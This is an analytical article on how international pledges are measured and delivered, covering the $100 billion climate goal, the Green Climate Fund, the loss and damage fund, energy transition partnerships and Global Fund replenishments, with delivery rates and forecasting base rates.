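# How often are international technology cooperation pledges delivered, and how far should forecasters discount new ones on AI?

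## What counts as a pledge, and what counts as delivering it?

An international cooperation pledge is a public promise of money, goods, technology, training or action that does not yet legally bind the government, international body or company that makes it. Governments make these pledges at climate conferences, at fundraising rounds for global health and, since 2023, at summits on artificial intelligence, mostly for the benefit of poorer countries. How well they appear to keep them depends a good deal on the measure used. By the end of March 2026, donors had pledged $12.65 billion to the latest round of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, against a target of $18 billion. They had paid in $921 million, according to the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026). The round could be described as 70% funded, as 8% paid by the fund's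 own calculation, or as ahead of schedule, since earlier rounds had brought in slightly less by the same point.

### From the announcement to the outcome

Announcing a pledge commits the donor to very little. The World Bank, which acts as trustee for many international funds, defines a pledge in the glossary of *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* as a donor's "expression of interest" in contributing. IATI's *TransactionType codes (included 2.03)*, a proposal for the data format in which many donors publish their aid, defines it as "indicative, non-binding advice" of money to come.

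Donors make many pledges in replenishments, which are fundraising rounds for an existing fund, usually held every three years. The fund has good reason to keep a list of these pledges. When a conference has no fund behind it, someone else has to compile the list. For example, after a 2020 conference in Brussels on aid for Syria and its neighbours, the European Commission (2022) commissioned a report whose compilers had to ask each donor and development bank what it had contributed, then check the answers against a UN database.

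A pledge becomes a legal obligation when the donor signs a contribution agreement with a particular fund, fixing the currency, amount and payment dates. Some signed agreements remain conditional because the donor's parliament still has to approve the money. Even a signed agreement does not guarantee full payment. In May 2026 the British government told the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund, that it would pay £815 million of the £1.62 billion it had pledged for 2024–2027, although it had already signed for the full sum (Gabbatiss, 2026, *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor*). At the fund's next board meeting, a civil-society observer objected that no donor had ever gone back on a signed agreement in this way, according to *DAILY UPDATES* (GCF Watch, 2026), an account by campaigners who follow the board.

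Cash comes later, often in instalments. A fund's conversion rate is the share of the pledged money it has received in cash by a given date. The Green Climate Fund is one of the few bodies that publish all the early stages side by side. Its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) listed $10.64 billion announced for the second replenishment, $10.01 billion under signed agreements and $5.52 billion paid in by 31 July 2026. The paid-in figure includes promissory notes (written promises to pay on demand) as well as cash, so some of that money may still be in the donors' treasuries.

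A lot of aid never passes through a fund. When a government pays for a project directly, it records a commitment, which in aid statistics means a firm written obligation backed by a budget. This definition comes from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that collects the world's aid data. The OECD's *Commitments’ interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022) found wide differences in how donors apply it. Some governments count mere political pledges as commitments. Australia mostly uses the word for a multi-year spending budget, while Denmark reserves it for signed, legally binding agreements. Norway thought that anyone who wants to measure what donors do should ignore commitments and look at payments.

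Other bodies use "commitment" differently again. At the World Bank, it is the liability a fund takes on when its board approves a project. *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms*, a guide from the MPTF Office, which administers UN pooled funds, defines it as a donor's signed promise, whether or not the donor has paid. The word can therefore refer to money promised by a fund or to one, and readers who see it in a press release need to find out which meaning the writer intended.

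Disbursement is the payment of the money to the intended country, project or grantee. The OECD records this too, with a lag. According to its *ODA* (2024), it publishes donors' totals each April for the previous calendar year and adds the detail by country and project in December, so a payment made in January 2025 does not appear at project level until December 2026. The OECD also warns against comparing commitments and disbursements for the same year, because it records a commitment in full in the year of signature but records disbursements as they happen. If a donor signs a five-year, $500 million programme in 2026 and pays out $50 million that year, the 2026 figures suggest a delivery rate of 10%, even though the programme may be exactly on time.

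The share of pledged aid that donors pay out and the share of committed aid that they pay out are different measures, and they seem to have different causes. *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements*, a working paper from the UN University's development economics institute, covers 22 donor governments from 1970 to 2000. Donors paid out a larger share of their pledges when they tied the aid to purchases, and that share rose over the period. The share of commitments paid out was lower for G7 countries and for donors that gave mostly grants, aimed at poorer recipients or faced strong checks and balances at home. Although the data are old, they are a reason not to use the payment rate from one stage to estimate the rate at another.

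The money is supposed to produce outputs and outcomes. An output is what a project directly produces, such as a network or a group of trained people. An outcome is the change that follows, such as more people online or fewer deaths. Practitioners constantly confuse the two, according to INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide from a British organisation that trains charities. Digging a well is an activity and the finished well is an output, but a training course is harder to classify. Some definitions count only the course as an output. Others, including the OECD's, also allow some of the early changes that follow, and INTRAC gives what the trainees learned as an example.

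This matters most for capacity building, meaning training, equipment and institutions that should let a country do something for itself. The official UN indicator of international support for capacity building is a sum of money, which doesn't measure whether anyone learned anything. According to the World Bank's *Goal 17*, the indicator's title refers to the value of assistance "committed" to developing countries, while its definition counts gross disbursements.

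The data become sparser between pledge and outcome. At first, one body keeps a single list in dollars. Once the money enters a fund, it mixes with everyone else's, and no one can say which clinic a particular euro paid for. It then goes to hundreds of grantees, who report in their own units and on their own schedules. Outcomes are also hard to measure because they require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The Global Fund's *Eighth Replenishment* page suggested that up to 23 million lives could be saved, a figure nobody will be able to check against a list.

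### Four choices behind any delivery rate

Even if delivery means only the money donors have paid to a fund, the delivery rate depends on whether one divides those payments by the estimated need, the fundraising target, the amount donors announced, or an adjusted version of that amount. *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding*, by the HIV information charity i-Base, reported that the fund's target for its latest round was $18 billion, which was also its estimate of what its 2030 goals would require. If every donor paid in full, the round would cover 70% of that need. The announced amount is not firm either, because i-Base noted that at least one donor holds back part of its pledge for technical assistance.

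Adjustment deserves the most suspicion, because it tends to take the failures out of the sum. The Trump administration annulled a $3 billion American pledge to the Green Climate Fund's second replenishment in early 2025, and that pledge no longer appears on the fund's list. The British cut came a year later. Here are the same $5.52 billion of payments over four denominators, using the fund's figures, the annulled American sum and the total that GCF Watch reported after the British cut:

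| Denominator | Amount | Share paid by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pledges, including the annulled American one | $13.64bn | 40% |
| Pledges on the fund's list | $10.64bn | 52% |
| Signed agreements on the fund's list | $10.01bn | 55% |
| Pledges after the British cut | $9.6bn | 58% |

When a donor cuts its pledge, measuring payments against the reduced amount raises the delivery rate. Britain had paid £655 million by the end of July, which is 40% of its original pledge and 80% of the reduced one. The Global Fund reports the $11.9 billion it has received from its previous round as 86% of "adjusted" pledges, but that is 76% of the $15.7 billion that Euronews (2026) gives as the amount raised.

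Some adjustments are fair, such as those for exchange rates, because donors pledge in their own currencies. Japan pledged 154 billion yen to the Green Climate Fund's first round, which counted as $1.5 billion at the 2014 reference rate and would be worth $978 million at the July 2026 rate. Few people would say the yen's fall meant that Japan had broken a third of its promise.

The deadline can change the delivery rate as much as the denominator does. The Green Climate Fund's second replenishment runs to the end of 2027, so having half the money with seventeen months to go may be about what the donors agreed. But the fund also wants donors to turn every pledge into a signed agreement within one year. In January 2026, more than two years after the pledging conference, the signed share was just over 90%, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), an independent monitor of climate funds. A forecaster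 should have said no if asked whether donors would sign everything within a year, but yes if asked whether they would eventually sign nearly everything. Many pledges have no deadline, so they can't be counted as late.

Additionality is the question of whether the promised thing is new, or would have happened without the pledge. In 2019 the British government promised £11.6 billion of climate aid over the five financial years to 2025–26. Carbon Brief found that it spent £12.8 billion (Gabbatiss 2026, *How the UK spent more than £11.6bn on climate aid since 2021*), but the government had also changed what it counted as climate aid. The UK's aid watchdog found that this change added £1.724 billion to the total without any new and additional spending for developing countries (ICAI, *UK aid’s international climate finance commitments*). Carbon Brief puts the doubtful part at £2 billion (Gabbatiss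 2026, *UK relied on £2bn of ‘questionable accounting’ to hit its climate-aid goal*). Without that, the total is about £10.8 billion, which is below the target.

Delivery is even harder to judge for mobilised finance, meaning private investment that a public body credits to its own money or guarantees. Gabbatiss lists £229 million of British aid for a group that uses public money to attract private capital to projects, including a solar farm in Uganda. If the investors would have built the solar farm anyway, the aid mobilised nothing. Financial records can't show whether they would have, so someone has to estimate it, and that is normally the body claiming the credit.

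The measured delivery rate also depends on who does the counting. Britain does not routinely publish its progress towards its climate-aid targets. It reports to the UN two years late and without a breakdown by financial year, so Gabbatiss had to assemble the £12.8 billion from freedom-of-information requests covering at least 493 projects, funds and institutions. A fund's own records may be out of date or overstate delivery. On 31 July 2026, eleven weeks after Britain had given notice of its cut, the Green Climate Fund still showed the full British pledge. The fund also lists the first-round American pledge as $2 billion, fully paid, and the round as a whole as 99.9% paid. But Gabbatiss counts $4 billion in American pledges as withdrawn in 2025, of which $3 billion belonged to the second replenishment, leaving $1 billion from the first round. Including that $1 billion in the total pledged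 lowers the first round's delivery rate to about 90%.

A fund needs a list of what it can expect to receive, so it can sensibly delete dead pledges without acting in bad faith. But the resulting list can't be used to measure how often donors deliver what they pledge.

### Base rates, and two quantities that are easy to confuse

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. If a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks and finished 5 of their last 20 kitchens on time, the base rate is 25% and the reference class is those 20 kitchens. Using every kitchen built in town last year, or only the builder's large ones, could give a different rate, and choosing between these sets is a matter of judgment. The choice is wider for pledges, because the term covers both signed contributions to an established health fund and a company's promise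 at a summit. Most of the work of forecasting is deciding which past cases a new announcement resembles.

A base rate also depends on what is being counted. Most published figures give the share of pledged money that arrived, while most forecasting questions ask whether a pledge will be delivered in full by a given date. The two measures can give very different rates.

Suppose ten donors each pledge $10 million and each pays $9 million. The average share delivered is 90%, but no pledge is paid in full. If nine donors instead pay everything and the tenth pays nothing, the average is still 90%, but nine of the ten pledges are paid in full. A forecaster should put the probability that a similar donor will pay its full $10 million close to zero in the first case and at about 90% in the second, but can't tell the cases apart from the average alone. The share eventually delivered also hides late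 payment. If all ten donors pay in full a year after the deadline, that share reaches 100%, but the rate of full delivery on time is zero.

A joint pledge is less likely to be delivered in full than a similar pledge from one donor. If a $100 million programme depends on ten donors, and each has an independent 90% chance of paying in full and otherwise pays nothing, the expected total is $90 million, but the chance of receiving the full $100 million is about 35% (0.9^10). Real donors are not independent, because recessions and aid cuts hit several of them at once. This makes full payment somewhat more likely than 35%, but it also makes a large shortfall more likely.

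All of this is easiest to apply to money, which has a unit and usually a recipient with a bank account. Goods such as vaccine doses or laptops come close, though a dose that arrives just before it expires counts as delivered even if it is never used. Promises of technology (a licence, a design, the know-how to use them) seldom state an amount, so there is often no total to measure delivery against. Training could be measured by the number of people who finish a course, but the official statistics count the money instead. A new institution can have a name, a host city and a launch event long before it has a budget or any staff, and it is much easier to tell whether it exists than whether it does its job.

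## How much of the promised climate finance arrived?

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020. They missed the target in 2020 and 2021, met it for the first time in 2022, and have met it in every year with data since. The word "mobilise" allowed them to count loans and private investment as well as grants, and most of the argument over whether they kept the promise is about whether those should count.

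The OECD has tracked the goal since 2015 at the request of donor countries. By its count, finance came to $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021, $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Governments extended the goal to 2025, but the OECD does not expect data for that year before 2027.

The totals for the last two years break down as follows, using figures from the OECD, Carbon Brief and the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. Adaptation means preparing for the effects of climate change, such as floods and drought, rather than cutting emissions.

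| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 132.8 | 136.7 |
| Public money given or lent directly by governments | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| Public money through development banks and funds | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Private money mobilised | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| *Part of the total for adaptation* | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| *Part of the total reaching low-income countries* | 8.4 | 9.6 |

Export credits make up the small remainder. Direct government finance fell by 12% in 2024, but the total still rose because private finance grew by a third. That growth did little for the poorest countries, which received only 3% of mobilised private finance between 2016 and 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the total rose by about $21 billion while the amount reaching low-income countries fell by $1.5 billion from a peak of $11.1 billion, according to the OECD. Their share fell from almost 10% to 7%.

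### A forecast that was too gloomy

In 2021, after the first deadline had passed, the OECD published scenarios for how climate finance would grow. They showed donors reaching in 2025 the level they in fact reached in 2022. This was an easy mistake to make. Finance grew by $6.3 billion between 2020 and 2021, and a straight line through those two years reaches about $115 billion in 2025, almost exactly the 2022 figure. Donors instead reported a rise of $26 billion between 2021 and 2022.

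One miss does not prove that informed forecasters are generally too pessimistic, but this one has a plausible explanation. Dozens of governments and banks contribute to the total, in several kinds of money and under loose rules about what counts, so it can rise sharply once enough of them want it to. Donors did miss the deadline, but anyone who concluded in 2021 that they had broken their promise would have been wrong about the next three years.

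Donors also kept the national promises that made up the total reasonably well. Most had announced multi-year targets for their own public spending, which together totalled about $42 billion a year before 2026, according to Gabbatiss (2026) in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*. Direct government finance came to $43.9 billion in 2024. Some donors, including Germany, missed their targets, while others, including France and Britain, exceeded them.

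This record is a weak guide to whether countries will meet the next goal, which is at least $300 billion a year by 2035. In 2021, forecasters had a full set of national targets to work from, but most of those expired in 2025. Only five countries have announced new ones, totaling $11.7 billion a year, and Britain is the only major donor among them. Many European governments have also cut their aid budgets.

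### Loans, labels and other people's money

Governments never agreed on how to count finance towards the $100 billion. The OECD defends its method by saying it follows what the parties to the Paris Agreement decided at their first meeting about which sources and instruments donors should report. Under the reporting rules, donors usually enter loans at face value and may add the grant equivalent (the part of a loan that amounts to a gift). In 2024, loans made up 67% of public climate finance and grants 29%.

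The main rival estimate comes from the charity Oxfam. Its report *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what rich countries gave up. It starts from the OECD's project data, keeps only the finance attributable to developed countries, and then makes three deductions.

First, Oxfam's estimates discount projects in which climate is only part of the purpose. Donors tag aid projects according to whether climate is a principal or a secondary aim, and each donor chooses how much of a secondary-aim project to report, from 30% to 100%. Oxfam counts 30% of such a project in its low estimate and at most 50% in its high one. It counts 85% to 100% of a project whose principal aim is climate. Relabelled aid would show up among the secondary-aim projects, as it did when Britain widened its definition of climate finance.

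They then replace each loan with its grant equivalent, which is the face value minus the present value of the expected repayments. A higher discount rate lowers the present value of the repayments and so raises the grant equivalent. In its general aid statistics, the OECD uses 6%, 7% or 9%, depending on how poor the borrower is. Oxfam uses the lender's own borrowing cost plus a margin for the risk of default. On that basis, the average soft loan from a government in 2024 had a grant equivalent of 34% of its face value. The average ordinary loan from the World Bank's main lending arm had a negative grant equivalent, because the bank could expect to make money on it.

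Finally, private investment counts as zero, and so do guarantees and equity stakes.

If a government makes a soft loan of $100 million for a water project with climate as a secondary aim, it could report between $30 million and $100 million as climate finance, depending on its rules. Oxfam would count between $10 million and $17 million (30% to 50% of the project, multiplied by 34%).

Across all projects, this gives $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024, at most about a third of the official total in either year. The earlier *Climate Finance Shadow Report*, by Oxfam and the charity CARE, put 2022 at $28–35 billion, but Oxfam has since refined its method, so the years are not strictly comparable. The choice of discount rate now matters much less than it did, because donors' borrowing costs have risen towards the OECD's fixed rates. For government loans in 2024, Oxfam's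 figure is about 82% of what the OECD's rates would give. Most of the gap between Oxfam's estimate and the official total arises because the official total counts loans at face value, and about a third arises because Oxfam leaves out private money.

Several of Oxfam's choices are debatable. Counting guarantees and equity as zero lowers its estimate, since guarantees cost money when projects fail. Taking development banks' own climate labels at face value raises it. Oxfam also campaigns for more grants, just as the OECD works for the countries it is measuring. But they disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggest. In its press release, *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*, Oxfam accuses donors of inflating their contributions, but in its methodology note it accepts that the reported figures are not wrong and follow the way donors agreed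 to measure the goal.

The OECD and Oxfam disagree about what the promise was for. A $100 million loan at market rates pays for $100 million of solar farm and helps a country that could not otherwise have borrowed the money. But the borrower must repay it all with interest, so the lender has made no sacrifice. The 2009 wording was about mobilising money, which favours the OECD's reading. Oxfam's estimate is irrelevant to a forecasting question that resolves on the official total, but if the question is how much rich countries are likely to hand over, the official total is about three times too high.

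### The Green Climate Fund

A fund's accounts are simpler because it is clear whether a donor has paid. The Green Climate Fund has raised money three times, in 2014, 2019 and 2023. This table includes the American pledges that the fund's current list omits.

| Round | Donors | Pledged | Paid by 31 July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | United States | $3.0bn | $2.0bn | 67% |
| 2014 | All others | $7.32bn | $7.31bn | 99.8% |
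| 2019 | All (no American pledge) | $9.87bn | $9.85bn | 99.8% |
| 2023 | United States | $3.0bn | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 | All others | $10.64bn | $5.52bn | 52% |

The American figure for 2014 includes the $1 billion that the fund no longer lists. Adding that billion to the fund's current total gives $10.3 billion, the amount donors pledged at the time, according to Thwaites (2024) of the American environmental group NRDC.

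The United States has paid a third of the $6 billion it pledged. The other donors have paid practically all of what they pledged in the two older rounds. In the 2014 round, 46 of 49 donors paid in full, all except the United States, Colombia and Peru. In the 2019 round, 33 of 34 did, and the exception, Italy, had paid €280 million of €300 million.

These rates are very high, and they make a good reference class for signed contributions to an established fund by countries other than the United States. They give little indication of whether governments paid on time, because the Green Climate Fund publishes only running totals. In July 2026, Italy still owed the last €20 million of its 2019 pledge and had paid none of the €300 million it pledged in 2023, so it looks more slow to pay than unwilling.

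It is uncertain whether the 2023 round will end as well. By the end of July 2026, Sweden had paid everything, while several large donors, including Germany and Japan, had paid exactly half. Britain's cut to its signed pledge is the bigger worry. In the GCF Observer Network's *Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), civil-society observers protested that no fund policy provides for such a cut. If other donors do the same, signed pledges will be less reliable than the first two rounds imply.

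The opening total of a round can also rise or fall later. Reuters reported about $9.3 billion in pledges for the 2023 round, without the United States, in *UN Green Climate Fund pledges reach $9.3 billion in second replenishment round*, and the total had passed $10 billion before the British cut.

### The loss and damage fund

In 2022 governments agreed to create a separate fund for countries already suffering damage from climate change. Donors pledged $661 million to it a year later at the UN climate conference in Dubai. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports only about $144 million in new pledges over the following two years and warns that the start-up phase could use up most of the fund's money.

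Payment to the loss and damage fund has been slow but steady. In July 2025 the fund had $348 million available out of $789 million pledged, according to a statement by developing countries on its board in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. By early 2026 donors had paid in $446 million of $817 million, according to Climate Funds Update, which raised the share from 44% to 55%. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reported that 24 of the 27 contributors had signed agreements. Missing signatures evidently did not hold up most of the money, although in July 2026 the board still listed quickly converting pledges into signed agreements among its priorities, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group.

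Little or none of the money has reached anyone who has suffered damage. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) reports that the loss and damage fund had not disbursed "a single cent" to affected communities by mid-July 2026, and blames much of the delay on the World Bank's arrangements for hosting the fund. ActionAid is a campaign group, but its claim is consistent with New Zealand's position at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya. New Zealand argued that it was too early to give the fund more guidance because it had not yet approved its first funding requests (Hong, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, 2026). Nepal and China had suffered severe floods in August, and the board had provisionally set aside an extra $21.6 million so that countries could apply outside the normal window.

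Four years after the agreement, the fund has a board, a secretariat and more than half of its pledged money, but it appears to have approved no projects. A forecaster who scored only the conversion rate would call the fund a moderate success.

### Doubling adaptation finance

At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, developed countries promised to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025. Official figures are due in 2027, but the countries seem unlikely to have met the target. The OECD estimates that they needed to raise adaptation finance by $5.8 billion, or 18%, in 2025 alone, which means they had reached about 85% of the target by 2024. Adaptation finance grew by only 3% in 2024, and donors cut aid in 2025.

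The promise probably still did some good, since adaptation finance rose over the period, but adaptation's share of the total fell from a third in 2020 to a quarter in 2024. Governments set a new goal in 2025, before anyone could know whether they had kept the previous promise, to triple adaptation finance by 2035.

### The energy transition partnerships

In a Just Energy Transition Partnership, a group of rich countries, development banks and private lenders offers a coal-dependent country a large finance package to help it move to cleaner power. South Africa signed the first in 2021, and Indonesia and Vietnam followed in 2022. Each package was to arrive over three to five years. Of all climate finance deals, these partnerships most resemble large multi-partner technology announcements, and they have the weakest delivery record of the pledges in this section.

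The amount promised to **South Africa** is hard to establish. It grew from $8.5 billion to $13.9 billion by September 2025, according to Energize's *Billions pledged but JET funding slow to flow* (2025). The UK government's *12-month Just Energy Transition Partnership leaders’ update 2025* gives $10 billion from the partner countries, $12.4 billion including other governments and $13.7 billion also including development banks. The United States had left by then, cancelling what remained of a $56 million grant pledge and up to $1 billion of commercial investment.

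By May 2026 donors had allocated about $5.8 billion, or 41% of the largest total, as Molelekwa reports in *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance*. The share varied widely by donor. Germany had allocated all of its $2.68 billion and the World Bank all of its $1 billion, while Spain had allocated $3 million of its $2.28 billion, and a coal-transition programme of the Climate Investment Funds, a multilateral donor, had allocated $50 million of its $2.6 billion. Allocated money has been assigned to a project or programme but may not have left the donor.

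The type of finance explains part of the difference. The World Bank's billion was a loan to the government's general budget to support reforms, and Germany and France have made similar loans. Lenders can release such money as soon as the two sides agree on the reforms. They can't finance particular power lines or factories until someone has designed them well enough. An earlier UK government update said that $1.6 billion of commercial loans and equity depended on a pipeline of investable projects. Neil Cole, who manages financing for the South African government's transition unit, told Molelekwa that the country lacked prepared projects, not capital. Donors have an interest in that explanation too, since it shifts blame away from them, but it fits the pattern of who has allocated what.

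**Indonesia's** partners promised $20 billion and later raised this to $21.4 billion to make up for the American withdrawal. In September 2025, almost three years after the pledge, lenders had approved $2.85 billion and were considering another $6.2 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *JETP waits for takeoff* (2025). Yustika and Iyer (2026), in *Building credibility in Indonesia's energy transition*, put approvals at $3.1 billion a few months later. Only $295 million of the partner governments' $11.4 billion was in grants, which pay for early studies and permits. In August 2026 Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs said the country had used $3.93 billion, or 18%, according to Investortrust's *Why Bottlenecks and Fiscal Realism Are Slowing...* (2026). Given the earlier figures, this may well refer to approvals rather than cash paid out.

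The minister blamed the difficulty of negotiating contracts to sell power to the grid. Indonesia's other obstacles include slow permits and young coal plants with large debts. A parallel Asian Development Bank scheme was supposed to show how to close one of those plants, the 660-megawatt Cirebon-1, early. After three years of talks, the government cancelled the closure.

**Vietnam** is furthest behind. In December 2022 its partners agreed to mobilise $15.5 billion over the next three to five years (Huong Dung, 2022, *International partners pledge $15.5 bln for Vietnam’s green transition*). In February 2025 the partnership had picked eight projects but paid out nothing (Tri Duc, 2025, *$15.5 bln Just Energy Transition Partnership picks 8 projects in Vietnam*). The first funding, €547 million for a power line and the Bac Ai pumped-storage plant, came that May (Argus Media, 2025, *Vietnam secures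 €547mn in JETP funds for power system*). A €65 million loan for another hydropower plant followed in June. These loan agreements total about $690 million, or 4% of the promise, and the borrower draws on them gradually as construction proceeds.

Later announcements make the total look larger than it is. In October 2025 the EU presented a €430 million package for the Bac Ai plant (EEAS, 2025). Six European and other lenders had already agreed to provide up to €480 million for the same plant, so most of this is probably the same money. Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Vietnam mobilises over USD7 billion for just energy transition* reports that the government had "secured" more than $7 billion. But the same article puts the funding needs of all 24 projects in the pipeline at $7.04 billion, and only three of those projects had received any money from the partner countries.

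### The promises compared

The shares below are measured at different stages. Those for the funds count cash and promissory notes, those for the partnerships count allocations, approvals or signed loans, and the $100 billion row counts finance that donors reported for a single year. The partnership shares would be lower if they counted only cash.

| Promise | Deadline | Share delivered on time | Share delivered by now |
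|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year | 2020 | 83% | 137% in 2024 by the OECD's count; 33–45% by Oxfam's |
| Green Climate Fund, 2014 round | Set in each donor's agreement | Unknown | 90% (United States 67%, others 99.8%) |
| Green Climate Fund, 2019 round | Set in each donor's agreement | Unknown | 99.8% |
| Green Climate Fund, 2023 round | End of 2027 | Not yet due | 40% (52% without the United States) |
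| Loss and damage fund | None | Not applicable | 55% paid in by early 2026; nothing to communities by July 2026 |
| Doubling adaptation finance | 2025 | Data due in 2027 | About 85% of the target in 2024 |
| South Africa partnership | 2024–2026 | 41% allocated by May 2026 | 41% allocated |
| Indonesia partnership | 2025–2027 | 13% approved after nearly three years | 18% used or approved |
| Vietnam partnership | 2025–2027 | About 4% in signed loans by mid-2025 | About 4% in signed loans, at the last clear count |

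## How much of what was pledged for global health arrived?

Health pledges are easier to follow than climate pledges because much of the money goes through a few large funds. The Global Fund publishes the best figures on what donors have paid. Across all its rounds, donors have left 8.5% of their pledges unpaid, according to *From pledges to impact* (Welch and Laub, 2025), a commentary for Donor Tracker, which follows government aid. The true failure rate is lower, because the 8.5% includes money that donors kept to spend on related work themselves. But the round for 2023–2025 went worse than the two before it, and the Global Fund had to take back money it had already awarded to countries.

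### What the 86% leaves out

Donors announced $14.26 billion at the conference for the Global Fund's seventh funding round in September 2022. They pledged another $1.41 billion over the next two months, most of it from Britain, and later additions brought the total from $15.67 billion to about $15.85 billion. By 31 March 2026 they had paid $11.9 billion, or 75% of that total. The Global Fund reports 86%, measured against adjusted pledges.

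The Global Fund told its board in November 2022 that it had taken $1.99 billion off its announced pledge total. The deduction covered money that donors would withhold or earmark, pledges that depended on what other donors gave, and the risk of non-payment.

Donors to the Global Fund, including the United States, France and Australia, commonly keep part of their pledge and spend it themselves on technical assistance, meaning experts who help countries run their programmes. According to Aidspan, a watchdog for the Global Fund, donors want to have money at hand for this. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Seventh Replenishment* (2023) reports that these set-asides had grown to about $700 million. The fund's accounts show them as unpaid even when the donor has spent all of the money.

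The United States also put a condition on its pledge of up to $6 billion. It gives only one dollar for every two from other donors, as Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* explains. The other donors announced about $9.7 billion, enough to release some $4.8 billion of American money. The remaining $1.2 billion would fall due only if other donors gave more.

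Set-asides and unmatched American money together come to about $1.9 billion, nearly the whole deduction. This rough estimate suggests that the deduction included very little allowance for donors failing to pay, which makes the 86% more credible than it looks. The Global Fund also made the deduction at the start, before any donor had missed a payment, and, unlike the Green Climate Fund, it left doubtful pledges in the denominator afterwards. The 86% is therefore the better measure of whether donors paid what they owed the fund, while the 75% better shows how much of the headline total had arrived as cash.

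The United States probably accounts for most of the unpaid pledges. Devex's *$1.4B Global Fund cuts hit over 100 countries* reports that it had paid $1.8 billion by July 2025. Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* gives a later total of $3.12 billion, which is 52% of the US pledge, or about 65% of the part that other donors had matched. Congress had provided $1.65 billion for each of the 2024 and 2025 financial years, more in total than the country has paid. If the later count dates from about March 2026, the other donors together had paid roughly 89% of what they announced, before allowing for set-asides. The United States also lagged other donors at the Green Climate Fund, by a wider margin.

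Signed agreements were a better sign of payment here than at the loss and damage fund. By March 2026, donors had signed agreements worth $12.24 billion, and the cash received equaled 97% of that amount. About $1.6 billion of the adjusted pledges were not covered by a signed agreement. Three and a half years after the conference, a pledge that was still unsigned was a strong sign that the money would not arrive on time.

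### How the cash comes in

Each Global Fund round covers three calendar years, and donors usually pay in annual instalments. The table shows the share of adjusted pledges that donors had paid at the same points in successive rounds.

| Point in the cycle | Fifth round (2017–2019) | Sixth (2020–2022) | Seventh (2023–2025) | Eighth (2026–2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months in | Not available | 5% | 7% | 8% |
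| Three months before the end | Not available | 84% | 83% | Not yet due |
| End of the three years | 90% | 92% | Not available | Not yet due |
| Three months after the end | 95% | 92% | 86% | Not yet due |

Early figures have not helped predict the final ones so far. The seventh round started slightly ahead of the sixth and finished six percentage points behind it. Forecasters should therefore give almost no weight to the eighth round's 8%, which the Global Fund calls an "encouraging early indication".

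Payments to the Global Fund's seventh round looked normal until the last few months. In the sixth round, donors paid about $1.4 billion in the final quarter of 2022, which raised the share of pledges paid from 84% to 92%. In the seventh, they paid less than $0.5 billion in the six months from September 2025. Until the deadline passes, a donor that pays late looks the same as one that will never pay. In February 2026 the Global Fund was still telling its board, based on the September figures, that payment was on track, but by July it described the unpaid pledges as a concern.

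The sixth round looks better in this comparison than it should because its figures include a separate appeal for COVID-19, which donors paid unusually fast. Global Fund's *Financial Performance as at 30th September 2025* (2026) puts the sixth round's rate in September 2022 at 79% without that money. On a like-for-like basis, the seventh round was four points ahead with three months to go and fell behind only at the end. The same document lists $1.7 billion of seventh-round pledges as uncertain, about three-quarters of everything still outstanding.

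### A smaller eighth round

Donors have pledged less to the Global Fund's eighth round than to its seventh. They pledged $11.34 billion at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and later additions raised the total to $12.65 billion, or 70% of the $18 billion target. The seventh round reached 87% of the same target. The United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, and Britain cut its pledge from £1 billion to £850 million. France cut its pledge by 58%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. The drop could have been worse, since aid from rich countries as a whole fell by 23% in 2025, and Jerving (2025), in *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*, reports that health organisations had not expected so much from the United States.

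Smaller pledges are easier to keep, so the eighth round may deliver a larger share of its pledges than the seventh while bringing in less money. The Global Fund expects this, and deducted $0.59 billion from the eighth-round total, about 5%, compared with 13% three years earlier.

That deduction looks too small. The United States kept its matching ratio, so other donors need to give $9.2 billion before it owes the full $4.6 billion. They have pledged about $8 billion, which would release only $4 billion. The $0.6 billion shortfall would use up the whole deduction, leaving nothing for set-asides or defaults. Other donors may still pledge more, and Think Global Health also warns that the full American payment depends partly on whether they do.

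### Taking back grants

The Global Fund awards grants based on pledges, before most of the cash arrives. For grants running mainly from 2024 to 2026, it allocated $13.13 billion to countries, $625 million more than it expected to have, because it expected some countries to underspend. This approach works well when donors pay but leaves little margin for shortfalls.

In 2025 the Global Fund forecast that it might not be able to cover the grants it had made, and it cut them by $1.43 billion, or 11%. According to the inspector general's *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025), staff estimated how much of each grant would remain unspent on 30 June and set the cut at 16% of that, or $1.6 billion. They then restored $166 million after considering each country's circumstances, such as whether it was in crisis or also losing other aid. The process took six and a half weeks. The inspector general found no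 serious problems with it and concluded that later payments had confirmed the fund's assumptions about which donors would pay.

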